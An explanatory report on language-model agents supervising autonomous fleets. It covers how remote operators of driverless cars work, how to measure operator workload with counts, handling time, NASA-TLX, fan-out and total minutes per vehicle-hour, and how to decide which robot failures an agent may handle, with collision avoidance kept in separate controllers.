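# Language-model agents as supervisors of autonomous fleets, and what they do to human workload

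## What human supervision of an autonomous fleet consists of

An autonomous fleet is a group of machines, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots, warehouse robots or drones, that operate without a person at the controls of each one. People still supervise the fleet from a control room, often in another city. When a machine gets stuck or its software cannot interpret its sensor data, a supervisor investigates and helps it continue. Engineers have recently begun to try language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a layer between the machines and the supervisors. A program built on such a model monitors the fleet, fixes routine failures (ones that recur, show up in the available data and have a known, reversible remedy) and passes the rest to a human. Engineers hope this will give each person less to do or let each person look after more machines. Most tests so far have run in simulation,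 on recorded data or on a few robots, so these benefits have yet to be established for working fleets.

How much a language-model agent could take over depends on what human supervisors do now, and the best public record of their work covers road vehicles. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven replied: Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which run or develop driverless cars and shuttles. The companies call these staff agents, specialists or tacticians. This report calls them all operators and uses "agent" only for software.

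### The operator's jobs

Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, gathered the tasks of a control centre from earlier literature and divided them between two roles. A fleet manager watches all the vehicles for anything abnormal, handles dispatch (routes, schedules, charging), takes emergency calls and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. If remote help fails, a field operator goes out and moves the vehicle by hand. The two roles are separate because an operator needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening around the vehicle and what will happen next. Building it is so demanding that earlier researchers doubted one person could do it while also overseeing a fleet. In a small fleet, one person might still alternate between the two roles.

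A remote operator's tasks differ mainly in how much control they give the operator over the vehicle's motion. In remote monitoring, the operator watches a single vehicle and stands ready to make safety-critical decisions. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice while the vehicle controls its motion. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance in real time. Wolf and Krauss's group also list remote intervention, in which the operator gives short commands, such as ordering a vehicle to stop or allowing a stopped one to continue. When Wolf and colleagues wrote, German law forbade remote driving but let an operator propose a manoeuvre or approve one the vehicle proposed. Since 1 December 2025, a separate German regulation has permitted remote driving on public roads for a trial period, with official approval.

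The replies to the senator make it possible to set seven fleets side by side.

| Fleet | What prompts the operator | What the operator may do | Direct control of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A request from the car | Answer questions, indicate closed lanes, propose a path | None in service; an unused tool can creep a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | A request from the car or a rider | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short distance, reboot systems | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
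| Zoox | A request from the car; staff also monitor the fleet | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None |
| Motional | A request, usually from a stopped or slow car | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, direct it to move or stop | None |
| May Mobility | A choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Approve or suggest that choice | None |
| Aurora | A trigger from the truck | Give information or advice | None |
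| Nuro | Uncertainty or an unusual situation | Give limited, structured input | None |

None of the seven companies describes a remote operator who watches one vehicle continuously, as a safety driver in the front seat would. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them a case. The companies gave these accounts of themselves in letters to a critic in Congress. The letters describe the operators' jobs fairly well but contain very little about their workload. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report of the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that every company declined to state how often its operators step in.

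Emergency response is a separate job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 operators are on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, including an Event Response Team, based only in the United States, that deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, a remote operator in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Sometimes an outsider moves the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who got into a Waymo during a shooting and, with the company on the line, switched off the driving system and drove the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes.

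### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a driverless taxi that reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The driving software cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to the control room.

What the car does while it waits for help varies. Motional's cars make a safe stop before they ask for help. Waymo's driving system stays in charge and keeps working on the problem, whether or not the car is moving. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) had four teleoperation experts describe a remote-assistance session step by step. In all four accounts the vehicle sends a notification, and in three it manoeuvres into a minimal risk condition, which is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue.

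When a Waymo car requests help, software assigns the request to a free operator certified for that type of question. The operator reviews the scene using live exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and a replay of the moments before the request. The answer may be a yes or no, a note that a lane is closed, an instruction to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, a proposed path. The driving software checks the advice against current sensor data and accepts, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's published videos, the car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the car proceeds, the operator is free to take another request. If no advice gets the car moving, a roadside crew collects it.

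Handling time is the time an operator spends on one case, from opening it to being free for the next. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the average delay between request and answer only as "a matter of seconds". Transmission is a small part of that, with a median of 150 milliseconds one way to the American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Most of the rest is the operator looking and thinking, which can take much longer than average. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, estimates that a driver called into a scene already going wrong may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. The two figures don't really conflict, because his is for emergencies, while Waymo's average also covers routine tasks such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

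Waymo also says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an operator answers. This helps less when the car has to wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation and wait for it before driving on. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 pm, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Over eleven hours its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Ordinary traffic accounts for some of them, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

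### Whether advice is control

Waymo says that its operators advise the software, which does the driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, divides the roles the same way in a best practice it issued in 2023. Remote assistance supplies information or advice, and the driving system alone determines how to act on it safely. Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme against this guidance in 2025 and found that it conformed.

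In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) argues that the line between remote assistance and driving is in the wrong place, and that for current systems any assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. His example is a Waymo operator in San Francisco who told a car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. The person who decides to enter on red is ordinarily the driver and takes the blame, so Koopman questions what the operator was doing if not driving. He does not argue for blaming operators alone, which he doubts would make roads safer. In a later piece, *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he proposes six roles (operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer), each with its own part in safety.

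The companies' main reply is that the software would veto dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 counts against relying on that. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an operator in Michigan, who answered no. The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, but both are less likely because the operator worked from one of the American centres. It looks more like a human mistake that the car had no means of catching.

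A car can refuse a path when its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a signal means, because it asked for information it lacked. Waymo is right that its operators do not steer, but Koopman has the stronger argument about safety, at least for requests of this kind, because the outcome depended on the operator's answer. The same would be true if software had typed the "No".

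### Where a language-model agent fits

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Many current models also take images. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, which are commands the program can run for it. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task ends or a limit stops it. A supervising agent watches other autonomous systems and can act on them or call a person.

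Suppose a delivery robot has not moved for two minutes. The agent receives its latest status reports (position, speed, battery, operating mode), recent log lines with any error codes, and a still from the front camera. Its tools might let it fetch a newer image, check whether other robots have stopped on the same street, order a new route, or open a case for an operator. The agent fetches a newer image, which shows a row of bins across the pavement, so it orders a new route and checks a little later that the robot is moving. If the image were too dark to read, the agent would pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. The agent can act only through its tools, so if it has no command for releasing the brakes, it cannot release them, whatever text the model produces.

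All this takes seconds. A language model produces its output one small piece at a time, and each piece requires another pass through a network of billions of numbers. Images and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers add to the delay, and every tool call requires another round. A motion controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking, performs a short fixed calculation on the newest sensor readings tens or hundreds of times a second. At 17 mph, the speed of the car in Santa Monica, a vehicle covers about 23 metres in three seconds, so an agent with that delay is no use for avoiding a collision.

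The fleets in the table are already designed not to depend on a quick answer from a human adviser. Waymo's requests are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance, and Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no answer comes. A supervising agent can therefore take an existing place between the machine's own controller and the operator, where it would do much of the fleet manager's sorting and some of the remote operator's advising. Some robots also have a vision-language-action policy, a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. That policy is part of the machine, while the supervising agent is outside the machine and receives its reports.

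From that position an agent could save human work in three ways: fewer requests, shorter requests, and a better order among those that remain.

The agent can reduce the number of requests that reach a person by settling some of them first, but improving the vehicle can also reduce requests. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, and credits better lane changing and avoidance. Those are shares, so they don't show how far the total fell. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo added a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there have more context and request help less often. Neither company mentions a language model in describing these changes. Any effort to reduce requests is subject to Koopman's warning that machines may fail to ask for help when they should if managers press for a low count.

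A request should take the operator less time if the agent has already gathered the images, picked out the relevant log lines and drafted an answer for the operator to check. But measured time savings of this kind can have other explanations. Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a simulated car through a street by clicking on photographs. The average time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds with a display that hid unneeded items while the car drove itself. However, everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scene with the reduced one, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

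Ordering requests for help better matters when several machines need help at once. At 5 pm in San Francisco, for example, operators should help a car blocking an intersection before one waiting at the kerb. The number of cases and the time operators spend on each stay the same, but the machines that do the most harm by standing still wait less.

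## Measuring the human work before an agent is added

A fleet operator can't tell whether a supervising agent saves work without knowing how much work people did before it was added. For driverless road vehicles, nobody outside the companies has that figure, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned withheld it.

### What the companies withheld

The senator asked how often remote sessions occur, such as per vehicle-mile or per trip, and what share of them end with a human changing the vehicle's driving plan. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too fast for past figures to be useful, and that companies' figures can't be compared because there is no standard way of counting. Nuro declined to answer, citing security and confidentiality. Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets for everything it had not answered.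 Motional and Zoox gave no rate either.

Waymo revealed slightly more. According to its letter, Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan staffing, and requests per mile have fallen "materially". It treats the rate itself and its ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets.

Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on operator time per trip. About 70 operators on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is at most about 1.8 minutes per trip, including the time operators spend waiting for requests. Waymo's published figures don't show how many requests operators handle in that time, which depends on how busy they are and how long each case takes. If they are busy half the time and a case takes 30 seconds, there are nearly two requests per trip. If they are busy a tenth of the time and a case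 takes a minute, there is about one request in every six trips.

### Counting interventions

An intervention is any time a human acts on a machine or answers its request. A fleet using this definition still needs a rule for what to count. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an operator answers, so counting requests sent would give a far higher number than counting answers given. Counting only the answers that changed the car's plan would give an even lower number.

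For workload, the most useful denominator for interventions is the vehicle-hour (one vehicle in service for one hour), because operators also work by the hour. Interventions per mile also depend on speed. At one intervention an hour, a car averaging 10 mph in a city centre has one every 10 miles, and a car averaging 60 mph on a freeway has one every 60. A company that adds freeway routes can therefore improve its figure per mile without saving its operators any time. Interventions per task are easier to interpret for delivery or warehouse robots, but only if the tasks stay about the same length.

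Markey's office treats the frequency of interventions as evidence of how autonomous the vehicles are. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a report that the research organisation MITRE produced with industry partners, advise against using that frequency to judge performance. In their example, a car must cross a double yellow line to pass a vehicle blocking a two-lane road. One company has its cars request permission each time, while another has tested the manoeuvre extensively and lets its cars proceed without asking. Identical cars could have very different intervention counts with the same safe outcomes, and the company with more requests might be running the safer system.

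That is a good argument against ranking companies by their counts. It is weaker within a single fleet, where every request for permission takes up an operator's time whether or not the car needed it. But the example shows how easy the count is to game, since a company can lower it by letting the car decide more for itself, which reduces the work but may increase the risk. Rudin and colleagues propose ten other measures, several of which would help to expose this trade-off. They include collisions just after a remote assistant was involved, occasions when emergency crews have to work around a vehicle, and call-outs of a local team to recover one.

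A count also gives every case equal weight. Suppose operators handle 100 cases in a shift, of which 80 take 20 seconds each and 20 take three minutes each. An agent that settles all 80 easy cases cuts the count by 80% but the time spent on cases by only 31%.

### Handling time, delay and utilisation

In the same example, average handling time rises from 52 seconds to three minutes after the agent is added, because the operators are left with the harder cases. A manager who watched only that average would conclude that the operators had become slower. Handling time is best recorded by type of case, with the longest cases shown separately, because a few very long cases can occupy an operator while barely changing the average.

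Operators can shorten their handling time by answering before they have looked properly. Waymo scores its operators on correctness as well as handling time, which gives them less reason to rush. Operators can also split one long case into two short ones by closing it early and letting the machine open another a minute later. Linking repeat requests from the same machine in the log will reveal this. The measured handling time also depends on when recording starts. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote-assistance tool, which gives a definite start but leaves out the time the specialist took to notice the request.

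Response delay measures the same event from the machine's side, as the time between needing help and getting it. Senator Markey asked companies for the time between a vehicle's request and the start of a human's work on it, but most of those that gave a figure reported the transmission delay instead. His office found one-way averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. Those figures matter for safety but are almost useless for measuring workload.

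Rudin and colleagues' first measure, stopped vehicle response time, is more useful. It runs from an unplanned stop in the roadway until the vehicle moves again or a crew recovers it, so it includes any delay before the vehicle asks for help. They prefer to report the whole distribution of times rather than a count of stops longer than two minutes. With a fixed threshold, a control room could improve its score by rushing to vehicles that have been stopped for a minute and a half and neglecting those already past two minutes. A short response time doesn't prove that the workload is light, because it may only mean that many operators are sitting idle.

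Utilisation, the share of a shift spent on cases and other required work, shows how much of that idle time there is. It depends on what counts as the shift. May Mobility's operators are at work for eight and a quarter hours, of which the company counts 6 hours 55 minutes as active after breaks. Three hours of cases would be 36% of the full shift but 43% of the active time. Tesla refers to 7.5 hours of "in-seat active work", but this does not measure utilisation because its operators spend some of that time watching a queue.

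A daily average also hides peaks in utilisation. Zoox monitors utilisation across its centres in real time, and when it climbs too high the company can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service lowers utilisation by providing less transport, so utilisation needs to be reported alongside the amount of transport provided. A target of 100% utilisation is not sensible either. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a set of robots and found evidence that operators may be more effective working below their maximum capacity.

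Two operators with the same utilisation can have very different workloads if one switches machines more often. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide the work of each contact into choosing a machine, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that as a command. After each switch, the operator has to work out the new machine's situation afresh. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on how many robots one person could manage, however capable the robots were. Switching is harder in mixed fleets because the operator must also recall what each type of machine can do.

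Tener and Lanir (2025) make a similar point about road vehicles in *Guiding, not Driving*, a study of an interface for remote assistance. The operator usually enters a session without context and may not know how the vehicle got into its current position. Their interface therefore shows road signs the vehicle has already passed and warnings of what lies ahead.

Switches between robots are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of the effort they take. Returning to a robot after ten seconds is easier than taking over an unfamiliar one in another city. In a shared pool like Waymo's, almost every case is a switch, so counting switches adds little to counting cases. The count is more informative where operators have a fixed group of machines, though even there an operator can reduce it by staying with one machine while the others wait.

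### Measuring mental load

These figures don't measure how demanding the work feels. The usual questionnaire for that is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task or a shift, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the work was), performance, effort and frustration. A high performance score means the operator felt unsuccessful, so high scores are bad on all six scales. In the original version, the operator also picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload, and these choices determine how much weight each scale gets. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

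The plain average of the six scales can understate workload in control rooms, where the work takes little physical effort. An operator who sits at a screen may rate physical demand at 0 and everything else at 60, which gives a score of 50. Reporting the scales separately avoids this problem and also shows which ones changed. For instance, an agent might lower temporal demand while raising frustration.

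A single workload rating at the end of a shift doesn't separate a bad quarter of an hour from seven quiet hours. The scores can't be converted into staff time, and no score marks the point of overload. They work best for comparing the same people before and after a change. Operators who expect low scores to lead to staff cuts have a reason to rate the work as harder than it is, and collecting the ratings anonymously only partly reduces that worry.

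A secondary task measures workload without asking operators for their opinion. The operator supervises machines while doing something else, such as mental arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic completed indicates how much attention was left over. Olsen and Goodrich report that Jacob Crandall tried this with people driving a robot remotely. The drivers completed many more sums and drove marginally better when the robot did more of the driving itself, though very few people took part. The driving result matters because people can always do more sums by neglecting the robot. The method therefore belongs in a simulator, since in a live control room the extra task would compete with real vehicles for attention.

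Physiological measures, such as pupil size, heart rate and gaze, can track a person minute by minute without interrupting the work. They are harder to fake than a questionnaire but harder to interpret, because light affects pupil size and coffee affects heart rate. Olsen and Goodrich noted that eye-tracking can distinguish some kinds of activity but is hard to deploy in many of the places where people use robots. A control room with fixed desks is one of the easier places to use it, although staff may reasonably object to having their bodies monitored.

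### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can look after at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich derived it from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine runs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time, IT, is how long each contact with the operator takes. (They preferred the term "interaction effort", because most of a contact is thought, which nobody can time directly.)

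A machine that runs for NT and then needs IT of attention goes through a cycle of NT + IT. It therefore takes up the fraction IT/(NT + IT) of one operator. Dividing one whole operator by that fraction gives the fan-out:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a machine runs for 20 minutes without help and each contact takes one minute, fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21 machines. While the first machine runs, the operator spends a minute on each of the other 20 and returns to the first just as it needs help.

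This only works if the machines need help one at a time. If running times and contact times instead vary at random around the same averages (with exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption), several of the 21 machines will often need help at once. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about 3.2 minutes for one minute of help, with about 17 machines running at any moment instead of 20. To keep the average wait under a minute, the operator could supervise at most 12 machines.

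Rebuilding situation awareness further lowers the number of machines an operator can look after. If every contact needs an extra minute, the upper end of Koopman's estimate for emergencies, interaction time doubles to two minutes and the formula gives 11 machines instead of 21, even though the machines are just as reliable. With random timing and the same limit on waiting, the operator could look after only five.

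Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the idea of neglect to work out how many other robots an operator would have time for. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had already found a practical problem with neglect time. They had first measured it by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than the times people actually left robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they gave short, safe goals to robots they didn't trust.

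In 2004 they therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, AT, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out becomes AT/IT. They related the two times with the equation AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the contact during which the robot keeps working. Putting that into the new formula gives

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + O$$

If the robot works throughout the contact, O is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. For a taxi that stands still until it gets an answer, O is 0 and the example gives 20, because one of the operator's 21 machines is always stopped.

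Olsen and Wood tested their version in a simulated maze, where eight people raced to find ten targets with 18 robots available. The average number of robots moving at once was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around them. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the environment. The calculated interaction effort was about the same for all three types of robot, as it should have been with identical controls. This supports the formula only indirectly, because they used the formula to calculate the effort instead of timing it. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

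Motivation also affected fan-out. In earlier sessions some paid participants just waited for the time to run out, and fan-out rose once there were cash prizes for winning. A vendor's demonstration with keen staff may therefore overstate fan-out on an ordinary night shift.

The easiest way to inflate fan-out is to slow the robots down, because a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simplest robots to a third, fan-out rose from 0.9 to 2.5, although the robots were no more intelligent. Any claim about fan-out should therefore include how much work the fleet completed per hour.

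### Return on human effort

Research on robots that learn from their operators puts the completed work directly into the measure. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Ryan Hoque and colleagues studied fleets in which people take over individual robots for a while and every robot then learns from the recorded help. At each moment a rule decides which robots get a person. The researchers compared such rules by return on human effort, which is the average reward per robot divided by the average effort per human:

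$$ROHE = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{1 + E}\right]$$

M is the number of humans and N is the number of robots. R is the total reward the robots collect, and E is the total number of time steps during which a human is assigned to a robot. The 1 prevents division by zero, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs.

For a delivery fleet, the everyday equivalent is completed deliveries per operator-hour. Slowing the robots no longer improves this figure, because it reduces deliveries, but accepting only easy deliveries still does, so the mix of tasks has to stay the same. The measure also treats frantic and routine minutes the same, and it leaves out people who watch the fleet without being assigned to a robot. A short trial can undervalue the effort people put into teaching robots, because help given today may still benefit a robot next month.

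### Adding up the operator's time

What a fleet most needs to know is the total human time it uses for each hour a vehicle is in service:

$$H = c \times h + m + r + f$$

Here c is the number of cases per vehicle-hour that reach a person, and h is the average handling time in minutes. The other terms are in minutes per vehicle-hour: m for monitoring, r for reviewing the agent's decisions, and f for follow-up work such as incident reports and calls to a roadside crew. One person who does nothing but watch 100 vehicles adds 0.6 minutes to m.

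The invented figures below illustrate why all four terms matter. The agent settles 60% of the cases, and an operator then spends a minute checking each decision.

| Minutes per vehicle-hour | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases × handling time | 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 |
| Monitoring | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Review of the agent's decisions | 0 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |
| Follow-up work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
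| **Total** | **2.4** | **2.5** |

Interventions have fallen by 60%, but the total time has gone up slightly. If operators checked only one decision in five, the total would drop to about 2.0 minutes, a 16% reduction. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agent is wrong, which the total doesn't measure.

The sum is harder to manipulate than its parts, but a company can still lower it by moving work to people it hasn't counted. If the agent sends a roadside crew to a problem that an operator would have solved remotely, control-room time falls but the crew's work increases. Crews and rider-support staff therefore need their own totals. Each minute should also be counted under only one heading, since operators often watch the fleet while they wait for a case.

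### The log to keep before any change

A fleet can't reconstruct most of this afterwards, so the log has to start before the agent does. It needs at least the following:

- **For each case:** the machine, its location and software version, the type of problem, and the times at which it got into trouble, asked for help, reached an operator, received an answer and moved again. It also needs the time at which the operator was free for the next case.
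- **What happened:** the operator's answer, whether the machine accepted it or had already solved the problem, whether the answer was correct, and whether the same machine asked again soon afterwards.
- **Trouble without a request:** stops, collisions and recoveries in which the machine never asked for help.
- **For each shift:** who was on duty, their breaks, and the time they spent monitoring, switching machines and writing reports, with workload ratings from at least a sample of shifts.
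- **For the fleet:** vehicle-hours, miles, completed tasks, weather and any unusual events.

Recording the vehicles' software version matters because an update can change the number of requests overnight. Rudin and colleagues recommend tracking updates to the control room's software for the same reason. If either changes in the week the agent starts work, a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the agent.

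Companies already collect much of this data. Aurora ties each recorded session to the specialist's user identity. May Mobility enters operators' proposals in the vehicle's log and records their screens for whole shifts, which could help show monitoring time that a list of cases would miss. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. The baseline period should be long enough to include rush hours, nights, bad weather and, ideally, at least one bad day, because almost any agent tested in a busy fortnight will look worse than a baseline from a quiet one.

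## Choosing which failures the agent may handle and what it may do

Operators who have kept such a log for a few weeks can start to decide which failures to hand to the agent. Common failures are the obvious candidates because handing them over could save the most time, but a failure that comes up fifty times a day can still be a poor choice if the wrong response could hurt someone.

### Sorting the failure log

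Staff should begin by grouping the cases by what fixed them, because error codes hide too much. A robot that reports "path blocked" may have met a pallet, a person or a locked door, and each calls for a different response. Staff can then ask five questions about each group, starting with the ones that can rule the agent out:

1. How long can the machine wait before waiting does harm? If the answer is less than several seconds, the response has to come from the machine's own controller.
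2. What is the worst a wrong remedy could do? If it could injure someone, the agent must not have a command that could apply it.
3. Can someone undo the remedy, and how much work would that take?
4. Can the agent recognise the failure from the data available at that moment? Staff can test this by replaying old cases with the operator's answer removed.
5. How often does the failure occur, and how many minutes of operator time does it use?

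*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. It depends on how hard the action is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it, so human approval doesn't make a remedy easier to undo. The risk also depends on when the action is taken. Restarting a delivery robot's software is harmless while the robot is parked but much riskier when it is halfway over a crossing.

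Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent recognises failures, because some mistakes matter far more than others. An agent that correctly labels 98 of 100 blockages is unsafe to use if the other two are people it labelled as boxes.

Agents sometimes choose the wrong remedy. In the simulations of *WayFinder* (2026), language models that also read images suggested new waypoints when a robot stalled. On a simulated coastline, the smallest model had a recovery rate of 33% and a failed-recovery rate of almost 10%. Failed recoveries were waypoints that led the robot off a workable path or caused a new failure. In another simulated environment, the same model's failed-recovery rate was about 1%, so an error rate measured at one site may not hold at another.

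For failures that pass the safety questions, simple arithmetic shows whether handing them over saves time. Suppose an operator takes h minutes on a case and the agent picks the right remedy with probability p. Each wrong remedy costs people w extra minutes, and someone spends r minutes reviewing every case. The average human time with the agent is r + (1 − p)(h + w), because a person still has to solve the original problem when the agent gets it wrong. The saving per case is therefore

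$$S = h - r - (1-p)(h+w) = p\,h - (1-p)\,w - r$$

If a case takes two minutes to handle, review takes half a minute, and a wrong remedy adds eight minutes because someone has to walk over to the robot, the agent breaks even when it is right 85% of the time. At 95% it saves an average of one minute per case, and at 80% it loses half a minute. The formula covers only time, and nobody should use it to trade minutes against injuries.

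### Five failures in a warehouse

The table applies the questions to an indoor warehouse robot. The entries are examples, and each site should write its own based on its log.

| Failure | Frequency | Recognisable? | Remedy reversible? | Time available | Result of a wrong remedy | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked aisle | Often | Yes, from camera and map | Yes | Minutes | A needless detour | Order a new route |
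| Pedestrian in the way | Often | Usually | Waiting is, a collision is not | Under a second to stop, then minutes | Injury | Wait, or route the robot away |
| Sealed passage | Rare | Only once other routes fail | Yes, if the job is only on hold | Minutes | Endless retries | Put the job on hold and call a person |
| Sensor fault | Occasional | Partly | A restart is, if the robot is parked | Minutes, once parked | The robot drives with bad data | Keep the robot parked and propose a remedy |
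| Crash | Rare | The impact is, the harm often isn't | No | None to spare | Further injury or damage | Alert a person and gather data |

A blocked aisle and a sealed passage look the same at first because the robot stops in front of both. The route planner can find another way to the goal around the aisle, but not around the passage. An agent allowed to reroute robots therefore needs a limit on attempts, or it will keep ordering routes through a locked door.

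When a sensor is faulty, the agent may be relying on that same sensor for its evidence. A blurred picture could mean a dirty lens, a failing camera or steam in the aisle. A second robot's camera might show which it is, but a person should decide when the faulty robot goes back to work.

A crash here means that the robot has hit something. Backing away could do more harm if the robot has hit a person's foot or a rack that it is now holding up. While a person looks at the scene, the agent can usefully keep other robots out of the aisle, which is easy to reverse.

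### Why collision avoidance stays outside the agent

When a pedestrian is in the way, the robot must stop at once, and then something must decide how long it waits. A language model is fast enough only for the second task. A safety function such as stopping must meet its deadline every time, but the warehouse-robot supervisor in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) needs a median of 1.5 seconds for a model call, so half of its calls take longer.

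Faster models would shorten the delay but would still be unpredictable. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on the same simulated drone mission from identical starting conditions. In one mission, a model succeeded in only five of the ten runs, which would be too unreliable for a braking system, however quickly it reacted.

If the agent both chooses a movement and judges whether it is safe, one misreading of the scene can make both decisions wrong. A separate controller that works directly from the sensors can still stop the robot when the agent is wrong, provided the agent has no command to switch that controller off.

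### Summarising for the operator

Outside those fast functions, a fleet's operators have some choice about how much authority to give the agent. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), a paper on running computer services, separates the right to select an action from the rights to authorise it, carry it out and recover afterwards. An agent can hold any of these rights without the others, or none of them.

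In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) would give the agent almost no authority. They work at a NATO research centre in Italy, and in their experience the main bottleneck in many sea trials is the time people need to work out what state a vehicle is in and why. In one of their examples, a software process restarts, the acoustic link weakens, and the sonar occasionally loses track of the seabed. Each problem is manageable alone, but together they make the vehicle's navigation doubtful, and the operator has to work out which part changed first.

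Under one proposal, a language model would read the logs and alarms, write a short chronology and rank the likely faults. On board the vehicle, it could also help choose the most useful information to send over a slow underwater link. It could compare options for a new plan, but the operator and the existing planning tools would make the final choice. Any command to a vehicle would still go through the conventional control software and its safety checks.

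This would spare the operator much of the work of searching logs and lining up timestamps. But the operator would have to check the summary, and a neat but wrong chronology could take more time than having none. The risk is real because a chronology of faults depends on causal and temporal reasoning, and Celi and colleagues list weakness in both among the models' limitations. They argue from experience and report no experiment, though they suggest sensible things to measure, including time to diagnosis and operator workload.

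Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*, give a language model a similar role in ship-hull inspection, where it turns the operator's goals into structured tasks and summarises feedback. They say the interface reduces the operator's cognitive load but report no measurement of it.

### Proposing actions for approval

An agent has more influence when it drafts the command itself. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, built a system for underwater vehicles in which several language models share the work of checking whether the vehicle can do the mission, drafting a plan, and issuing the commands one at a time. The operator can revise the plan and can approve or edit each command before it runs. A structured database, called an ontology, supplies facts about the vehicle's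 equipment and each mission's requirements.

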